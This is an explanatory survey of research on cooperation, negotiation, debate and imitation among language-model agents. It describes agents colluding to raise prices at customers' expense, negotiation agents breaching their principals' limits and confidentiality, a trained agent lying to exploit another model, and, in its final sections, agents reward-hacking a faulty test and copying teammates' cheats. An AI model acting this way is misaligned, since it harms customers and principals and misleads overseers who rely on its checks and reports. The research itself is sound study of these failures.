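### Tournaments with the opposite ranking

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports on seven tournaments in which chatbots played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against fixed strategies. It describes Google's Gemini models as "strategically ruthless" and OpenAI's models as highly cooperative, which proved catastrophic in hostile conditions.

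Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two chatbots. Every player met every other, and strategies that scored above average then gained copies while weaker ones lost them. This happened over five phases. Each match ended at random after any round, with a probability that the chatbots knew, and their instructions told them to maximise their total score. In the tournaments with the newer pair of models, their cooperation rates were:

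| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's reputation for ruthlessness comes largely from the tournament in the bottom row. When matches were likely to be long, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated nearly as often as GPT-4o mini. It switched to defecting when matches averaged 1.3 rounds, as a player trying to maximize points should. By the end of that tournament, it had grown from 2 copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared. But each tournament ran only once, and the two models' average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. The reproduction rule turned this small difference in score into a large difference in copies.

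GPT-4o mini's behaviour is a better example of failed reasoning than Claude's last-round cooperation, because its instructions did give it the goal of a high score. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, then argued for cooperating because cooperation could build trust. This insensitivity to the future may be common among smaller models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, who could reciprocate later, than with shuffled partners. Most of the open models tested either cooperated a great deal in both conditions or cooperated more with shuffled partners.

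The last of the seven tournaments added Claude 3 Haiku, and all three chatbots cooperated more than 92% of the time. They differed most after they had cooperated and their partner had defected. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again in 62.6% of such cases, GPT-4o mini in 47.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.1%.

404 Media's headline, *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, turned these results into claims about entire products that didn't hold for the next versions. Affonso's study also found that GPT-4o mini cooperated more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 50.3% versus 28.5%. But the ranking reversed with their successors, as GPT-5 mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%.

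Even a single model version's cooperation rate depends heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in the tournament with long matches and 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games, which had different opponents and instructions, and usually a known last round. This gap is larger than the gap between Google's and OpenAI's models in either setting.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used another method and found that an OpenAI model was the most cooperative. Four models wrote complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Software then simulated populations of 12 players in which successful attitudes spread until one had taken over. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.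 Its highest rate was with GPT-5.4 mini, where it took over in 70% of runs with one of the prompts.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 mini would choose to cooperate, because the researcher had asked it to write strategies with all three attitudes. It may show that the model writes aggressive strategies badly. In the games behind the 70% figure, its aggressive strategies earned 1.4 points per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 2.8 against each other. Cooperative strategies can also lose to an aggressive majority. When eight of the 12 players began with the aggressive attitude and 10% of moves were flipped at random, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs across the four models.

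### The "unscripted alliances" study

Richter's University at Buffalo story about "unscripted alliances" is based on an experiment by Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024). In *Shall We Team Up*, they gave agents conflicting interests and avoided any hint that the agents should cooperate, including phrases such as "price war". The experiment had three parts and used a single version of GPT-4 almost throughout.

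In a guessing game, 24 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won. The more rounds of discussion they had beforehand, the more similar their numbers became. Wu and colleagues count this as cooperation because agents that choose the same number share the win. It does take some restraint, because if everyone has agreed on 33, an agent that secretly picks 22 will win alone. Claude 3 Sonnet's numbers, however, converged after one round of discussion and then spread out again.

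In the second part, two agents ran companies that sold the same product, and each set its own price for up to 1,200 rounds. Neither company could gain by changing its price alone when both charged 6, and their combined profit was highest when both charged 8. Agents that couldn't talk settled at about 7 after 400 rounds. Agents that could talk freely soon discussed prices, and one suggested in round 20 that both could profit by trying different ones. They began raising prices after about 30 rounds and ended near 8, at their customers' expense. When the researchers cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8, so talking evidently helped to keep them high.

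The third part simulated 100 people escaping from a room with three exits. Communication spread them more evenly over the exits but made little difference to how fast they escaped. After 15 rounds, slightly more people had escaped without communication. After 25 rounds, an average of 80.6 had escaped with communication and 78.6 without.

Richter's story credits the agents with an "innate ability" to establish cooperation, and Wu and colleagues use the same phrase when they report the price results. In their discussion, however, they argue that the agents learned to cooperate from what happened in the simulation. As evidence, they cite the gradual rise in prices and the fact that agents told to cooperate did so much earlier. This is plausible, but GPT-4's training data almost certainly included material about price wars and cartels, and caution in changing prices could also explain the gradual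 rise. The experiment shows that two copies of one model can reach a profitable agreement without instructions to cooperate, but not that chatbots from different companies would do so. Wu and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept that needs testing on other models.

### Bargaining in free text

Two studies from 2026 let models from different companies negotiate in their own words. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each had private projects that turned certain combinations of resources into points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither got anything. A game lasted four rounds.

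The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflicted. Suppose each agent could earn 100 points if it had the supply to itself. With no conflict, the pair can earn 200 together. With strong conflict the best total is only 100, so at least one agent has to accept much less than it wants. In the table, "share of best total" is the pair's points as a percentage of the most it could have earned:

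| Pair | Ordered too much, strong conflict | Share of best total, strong conflict | Share of best total, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with a copy | 22.7% | 68.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a copy | 30.0% | 63.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with a copy | 38.8% | 56.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
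| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 85.1% |

Under strong conflict, two of the three mixed pairs did clearly better than either model did with a copy of itself. They did so mainly by clashing less often, not by finding better deals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached the best possible allocation in 34.4% of rounds, compared with 38.4% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when interests conflict. Two copies with the same habits may be more likely to claim the same resources.

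Under strong conflict, copies of the same model earned 63% of the best total when they could talk, but only 18% when they couldn't. Mixed pairs never played without messages, so the benefit of talking is unknown for them.

Even when they could talk, the agents often missed the best allocation, although each model could find it alone when it had all the information. Some stuck to an early proposal or lost track of what they had promised. Others divided the resources equally, when both agents could have earned more points over four rounds by taking turns getting the larger share, even though an equal split looks more cooperative.

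Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied bargaining over money in 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. The seller's cost was 30 per unit, and the buyer could resell at 60. Their expected profits were

buyer: 60 × expected sales − T

seller: T − 30q

When the two profits are added, the payment T cancels out, so the quantity determines how much the pair earns and the payment only divides it. If demand were certain to be 40 units, for example, trading 40 would earn the pair 2,400 − 1,200 = 1,200. A payment of 1,800 would give each side 600, while 1,500 would give the buyer 900 and the seller 300. In the experiment, demand was uncertain, and only the buyer knew whether it was likely to be high or low.

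The agents alternated offers for up to ten rounds and could usually add messages. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement, and the pairs earned 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit before any penalty for delay. But 19.2% of negotiations by the weakest model from each company ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the most capable ones. The agents were told to reject such contracts, so these agreements were mistakes rather than generosity.

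Models from different companies divided the profit differently. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then paired the most capable model from each company, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in 1,440 negotiations. Gemini 3 Pro kept 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, even though it was good at finding deals with a high joint profit.

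The buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among Alibaba's three models, a wider range than the gap between the OpenAI and Qwen averages, so these figures don't support conclusions about a company's models in general. Instructions mattered even more. Each prompt stated how much a delay would cost each side, and these costs accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that came from factors the researchers varied. When GPT-5 mini played both sides, removing the free-text messages raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%.

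An agent that negotiates for a person can also cooperate too readily with the other side, as the customers' agents did when they began arguing for the seller. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested for this by giving agents limits, private information and rules about when to ask for approval. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The rate ranged from 18% for one version of Gemma 4 to 96% for a very small Qwen model. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the person the agent represented still gained, so a profitable deal doesn't prove that the agent followed its instructions.

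## How mutual adaptation can produce cooperation

Chatbots may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because people do so in their training text, or because post-training has made them agreeable. Neither explanation applies to two systems that each learn only to maximise their own score, and such pairs usually end up defecting against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, reports conditions under which such pairs cooperate. Its explanation starts from extortion, a way of playing the repeated game that forces an unequal split on the partner.

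### Extortion

In the usual version of the game, mutual defection earns each player 1 point per round. Call whatever a player earns above 1 its surplus. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that one player can choose a factor k and guarantee that, over a long game,

own average score − 1 = k × (partner's average score − 1)

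This holds whatever the partner does, and the extorter only has to remember the previous round. For k = 3, Press and Dyson give the probabilities in the second column of this table:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its previous move | Extorter's surplus − 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
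| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extorter goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the fourth column is 26 times the one in the third, so the fourth column must average zero too, which is the extortion formula with k = 3.

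The partner can't change the ratio, but it can change how much both players earn:

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average score | Extorter's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In effect, the partner receives a quarter of whatever the pair earns above 2 points per round. It can raise its own score only by raising the total, so a partner that keeps adjusting its play to earn more ends up cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated this with k = 5. In all ten runs they show, the partner made small changes to its play that raised its own score, and it ended at the best score available to it, 1.59, while the extorter got 3.94. A cooperative partner can earn 3 against tit-for-tat, which is the case k = 1.

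An extorter can't demand too much, because as k grows, the partner's best score falls towards the 1 point it could get by defecting. The partner can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extorter will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Refusing gains the partner nothing if the extorter never changes its strategy.

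Extortion works badly against another extorter. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that if two players each enforce a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), extortion strategies tend to evolve into less coercive ones.

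Two extorters can escape this deadlock if they can adapt. Every outcome except mutual defection gives the pair more than 2 points in total, and a player facing a k = 3 extorter gets a quarter of the excess, so it gains by sometimes cooperating after mutual defection. This applies to both players, so each has a reason to become less harsh.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts an agent's weights to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. When two agents learn the prisoner's dilemma this way, each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, and they typically settle on mutual defection. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues published LOLA, a training method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour will change its partner's next weight update. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*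 (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes later methods, such as M-FOS and Shaper, in which an agent plays through many of its partner's updates and learns from experience how to influence them.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why mutual adaptation can lead to cooperation. It distinguishes naive learners, which ignore that their partner is learning, from learning-aware agents, which observe that learning over many games. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

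Cooperation also emerged in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, but a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Without naive learners, the agents never saw how their behaviour could change a partner's. LOLA avoids this problem by simulating a partner that starts from the other agent's real weights and takes a few naive learning steps. An agent can learn extortion from this partner because it is naive, and can also learn cooperation because it is still similar to the real one. With many simulated steps, the simulated partner became too different from the real one, and both agents tried to extort each other.

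All these methods require the programmer to assign agents to fast and slow roles or build in assumptions about how a partner learns. Weis and colleagues tested whether in-context adaptation could produce cooperation without either.

### The Google experiment

An episode in this experiment was one game of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point per round and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. The agents were small recurrent networks, which keep a running record of the game in 128 numbers. They trained as follows:

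- Each agent learned only from its own rewards.
- It played half its episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, it played simple fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.
- Nothing told the agent which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the moves.
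- The researchers repeated the training with 10 random seeds, meaning 10 different random starting points.

Agents trained with either of two methods came to cooperate with each other. One method was a standard form of reinforcement learning called A2C. The other, called predictive policy improvement, trains the agent's network to predict how a game will continue. The agent simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the move with the better predicted score.

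To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the most profitable response. Against a player that cooperates whatever happens, for instance, that response is to defect.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
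3. They took two extorters from the second stage and trained them against each other. Within each game, each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more. Cooperative games also earned both agents more, so the weight updates reinforced this behaviour, and later games became more cooperative.

Training against the mixed group combines these stages. Playing against random strategies keeps the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. When the learners extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation.

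Each agent learns on two timescales. Within an episode, its weights are fixed, and it adapts only through its record of the moves so far, much as a chatbot adapts through its context. Across episodes, training changes its weights, which makes habits permanent. Each agent therefore learns quickly within an episode, which lets others extort it, and learns slowly across episodes how to extort others. Earlier methods had to assign fast and slow learning to different agents.

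Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design, and two of these changes led to mutual defection. In the first, they told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. The agent no longer had to work out how to respond, so its partner had no adaptation to exploit. In the second, they trained the agents only against another learner. Without varied opponents, the agents had no reason to become adaptable.

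The second change also affected the predictive agents' preliminary training, which used random moves instead of games between fixed strategies. Poorer training could explain part of their failure to cooperate. But the A2C agents had no preliminary training and defected too, so the lack of variety probably mattered.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. In the second stage, the predictive extorters earned more than their partners, but only about 0.9 points per round, less than the 1 point they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

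Weis and colleagues treat the fixed length of 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game, which they consider adequate for networks this small. A more capable agent, such as a chatbot, might use backward induction and defect from the start if it knew the length.

### Evidence from language models

Weis and colleagues suggest that large models could come to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt in context and train on varied material. This is plausible, but the networks in their experiment learned only this game. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models, although several related studies are relevant to parts of the explanation.

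Language models can adapt to an opponent within a game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) switched the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models responded within a few rounds.

It is less clear whether this makes them give in to extortion. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against fixed strategies, two of them extortionate. The harsher one enforced k = 3, so a model that always cooperated would have averaged about 1.8 points per round. The three reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, which earns 1 point per round. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, hardly distinguished between extortionate and generous opponents.

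In its written reasoning, one model, Qwen3-8B, calculated that defecting always earns more, which is correct for a single round but ignores the effect on the opponent's next move. Reminding it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total made it cooperate much more steadily with generous opponents, but its cooperation with extorters still collapsed. A model that reasons this way adapts to its opponent, but not in the way that makes extortion profitable.

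Extortion can succeed against a model whose weights are changing. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. When one copy was trained over periods that spanned several of its partner's updates, it averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner averaged 0.10. The partner would have done better by always defecting, so this went beyond the extortion that Press and Dyson describe. The researchers didn't pair two such exploiters, the case in which the Google explanation predicts cooperation.

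Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, came closer to testing what happens when both sides learn. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning on the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models consistently became greedy, even when they started out fairly cooperative, and adding earlier versions of the same agent as opponents didn't prevent this. The result shows that some variety among opponents isn't always enough to produce cooperation. It doesn't refute Weis and colleagues, because an agent's earlier versions may be much less varied than random strategies.

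Piche and colleagues got cooperation with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the training rule. The term reinforces moves that help an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B trained this way averaged 2.96 out of 3 points per round with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. They learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat, though two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

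The researchers then froze these agents and trained new ones to maximise their own reward against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave them a higher reward. A new agent trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it instead. In that game, the winner of a rock-paper-scissors draw valued the coins more, and the new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and let it take more coins. Training can therefore teach one language model to exploit how another responds in context, though here the agent used lying rather than extortion.

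Language models have shown some of the required behaviour, but not the whole sequence. To show that a commercial chatbot became cooperative this way, its developer would need evidence that it trained against other adapting agents with conflicting interests, and that its cooperation rose during that training. The developer could then repeat the training with identity labels or without varied opponents. If the explanation is right, either change should make cooperation collapse.

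Outsiders could run a weaker test by pairing the chatbot with a partner that always cooperates. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat, since cooperating with them brought no benefit. If a chatbot told to maximise its own points kept cooperating with the always-cooperating partner, its cooperation would more likely come from training on human text or from post-training.

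## What chatbots pick up from each other during a session

Chatbots in conversation can read and reuse each other's answers, reasoning and computer code, whereas a player in a repeated game sees only its partner's moves. Through the same in-context adaptation, a chatbot can pick up corrections and good methods from its partner, but also mistakes and ways of cheating. Researchers have studied useful copying mainly in debates, where models revise their answers after reading each other's. They have studied harmful copying mainly through reward hacking, where a model passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

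### Debate between models

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed a procedure that most later studies follow:

1. Each model answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. The software shows each model the other answers and asks for an updated one.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the models still disagree, the most common answer counts.

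In the main tests, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 77% for one copy alone, 81% for a majority vote among three copies, and 85% for debate. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so debate's lead over the vote could be due to chance. The lead was larger on long sums, where accuracy was 82% for debate and 69% for the vote.

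Du and colleagues also ran a small test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard worked on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and they solved 17 when they debated. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again from the beginning.

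- ChatGPT added 40 minutes before the restart, 20 for the restart and 60 for the remaining 120 GB. Its answer of 120 minutes ignored the need to begin again.
- Bard calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but then let Carla keep part of her first download. It also got a wrong total, 100 minutes.
- After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100, which gives the correct 160.

A vote could not have produced this answer, because neither model gave it at first. ChatGPT may have taken the 100 minutes from Bard, or it may have corrected its own mistake, since a debate gives every model a second attempt. The test didn't include a comparison in which ChatGPT revised its answers alone. With only 20 problems, the rise from 14 to 17 could also be luck.

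### Debate against a simple vote

A majority vote costs less than a debate because nobody has to read anyone else's answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two on seven sets of questions, using five copies of the same small model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Model | One copy | Vote | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
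| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the improvement that others had credited to debate. The table makes debate look somewhat worse than it was. Debate's whole deficit with Qwen after two rounds comes from the simple arithmetic set, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%.

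To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues treat a model's belief as a collection of units, each standing for one possible answer. The model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the units. Whenever it reads an answer, it adds one unit for that answer. Suppose a model has two units for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so it is right with probability 2/3. It then reads one answer from an equally reliable copy.

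- With probability 2/3 the copy is right, and the model's probability of being right rises to 3/4.
- With probability 1/3 the copy is wrong, and the probability falls to 2/4.

The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove the same result for larger groups and more rounds, if each model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models it reads.

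The proof assumes that models count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If sound reasoning persuades a model more often than unsound reasoning, average accuracy will rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with a rival one, in which answers are evidence about hidden concepts and debate can improve on the first vote. Which theory applies depends on how much more persuasive right answers are than wrong ones. The difference was small among Choi and colleagues' small models, judging by the copies' average accuracy, which hardly changed from round to round.

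In one variant, the software locked in any correct answer as soon as a copy gave it. Qwen's average rose to about 83% after five rounds, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. A more practical variant, which let each copy keep its answer if it matched the majority, scored 75.2%, better than ordinary debate but below a plain vote.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with revising alone, which the ChatGPT and Bard test did not do. Some groups of ten copies of a model debated, while in other groups each copy revised its own answer without seeing the others' answers. With three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, debate was no more accurate than revising alone and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

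Different models might learn more from each other than copies of the same model do. *PACE* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which each message came from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. The mixture beat the average of the two models debating separately in all four debate designs, but beat the better of the two in only three. The published results can't be compared with a vote over repeated answers, so they can't show that the exchange itself helped.

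### How a group loses a right answer

Suppose three models work on Carla's download. Model A correctly answers 160 minutes, while models B and C answer 120. A vote gives 120. In a debate, B and C may check A's reasoning, find that they left out the second download, and change to 160. But A also sees that B and C both answered 120. If it treats their agreement as evidence and they don't change their answers, all three models end up agreeing on the wrong answer.

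The final answer in that case is 120 with or without the debate, so accuracy stays the same. But after the debate all three answers match, so a person reading them no longer sees the disagreement, which was the only sign that something was wrong.

If A and B answer 160 and only C answers 120, the vote is right from the start, and debate can't improve it. Debate beats a vote only when it rescues a right answer from the minority or finds one that nobody had. It does worse when the majority is right and changes its mind. Take 100 invented questions:

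| Models right at first | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 40 |
| Two | 30 |
| One | 20 |
| None | 10 |

Suppose a majority vote gets 70 questions right. If debate then corrects 5 of the 20 questions that only a minority got right, but gets 3 wrong of the 30 that a majority got right, the group's score rises to 72. If it corrects 2 and gets 6 wrong, the score falls to 66. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did only slightly better than voting on average, and that many of its gains and losses cancelled out.

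Models often abandon right answers when they debate each other. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. Debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 21 of the 30 cases, though the drop was often small enough to be due to chance. Models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other model shared it. Promising the models a payoff for correct answers didn't help.

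The group with one of each model shows why "debate helped" can be a weak claim:

| Questions | GPT-4o mini alone | Group's vote before debate | Group's vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 74.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Exam subjects | 82.6% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| School mathematics | 93.2% | 86.8% | 90.2% |

Debate improved the vote on two of the three sets, but GPT-4o mini would have done better without its partners on all of them.

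A model that is alone in its answer can face strong pressure to change it. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge answers and found that wrong partners swayed the correct model in 35–40% of the cases that began with a disagreement. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups, up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer. Du and colleagues found that prompts encouraging models to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

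Some disagreements survive debate, however. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions, with each model assigned a different role. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). The lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%), so always following it would be a bad rule, but always following the majority loses a right answer on 10% of all questions. When GPT-4o was asked to read the debates and overrule the majority, it corrected 70 wrong answers but changed 94 right ones to wrong.

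On questions of opinion, chatbots may express far more agreement than they act on. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave groups of two or three models friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet models ended with their first choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. By contrast, GPT-5 switched sides more than half the time in the debates on moral dilemmas, but the set-up of those debates favoured changes of opinion. Qian's models also restated their choice at every turn, which may have made them less likely to change it. Either way, a friendly reply is poor evidence that a chatbot has learned anything from its partner.

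### A programming task with a faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the most extensive study of harmful copying. Vaid ran 17 experiments, recording the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, but that total counts each agent once per round, so there were fewer separate agents. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

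Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong result. Suppose the task is to double a number, but one test expects 7 when the input is 3. Correct code returns 6 and fails that test. An agent could cheat by writing code that returns 7 for 3 and doubles everything else. The instructions forbade this and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code that failed one test.

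Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave each team a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents were also more likely to see a cheat if they were working on a problem on which agents tended to cheat anyway.

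Later experiments avoided the second difficulty by placing a cheat in only some of the records. They showed that a teammate's example has a large effect, even after allowing for the other influences. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. With three, the rates were 100%, 94% and 68%, respectively.

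The task is also a worst case, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test, so every accepted submission an agent saw was a cheat. In ordinary programming, most accepted work would be honest, so agents would also have honest examples to copy.

### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The accepted label may act as permission, by indicating that the rule doesn't really apply. Or the teammate's code may supply a method, by showing the agent something that works when everything honest fails. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna help to separate the two:

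| What the agent had in front of it | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Empty record, with the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 59 of 172 (34%) |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
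| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the permission explanation. Neither group had seen a cheat, so the sentence about acceptance raised cheating sevenfold without showing agents how to cheat. The last two rows also support this explanation, since the code was the same and only the note differed. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. That reasoning may not reveal the real cause, so the experiments with labels are stronger evidence.

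Many agents copied an unlabeled cheat, and most copied one marked as rejected in the record. Permission doesn't explain either result, and the example itself seems to have mattered. Agents could also run the visible tests and see that the cheat passed, whatever its label.

An unlabelled cheat raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64%, and acceptance raised it further to 96%. The comparison is rough because it spans different experiments, but on these figures the example accounts for more of the increase than the approval. However, an example from a teammate also shows what teammates do, so it may imply that cheating is allowed. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

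Seeing a teammate cheat made the agents much more likely to cheat, but it didn't teach them a new skill. A third of the team agents had cheated before they saw anyone else do it, so GPT-5.6 Luna already knew how to write code for one particular test.

### Cheating again on a new problem

Agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next, which suggests they were not merely copying code. Vaid tested this with 168 conversations that each contained two problems. On the first problem, half the agents found an accepted cheat in the record, and the other half found an empty record. On the second, the record was empty for everyone. Of the agents that had seen a cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others.

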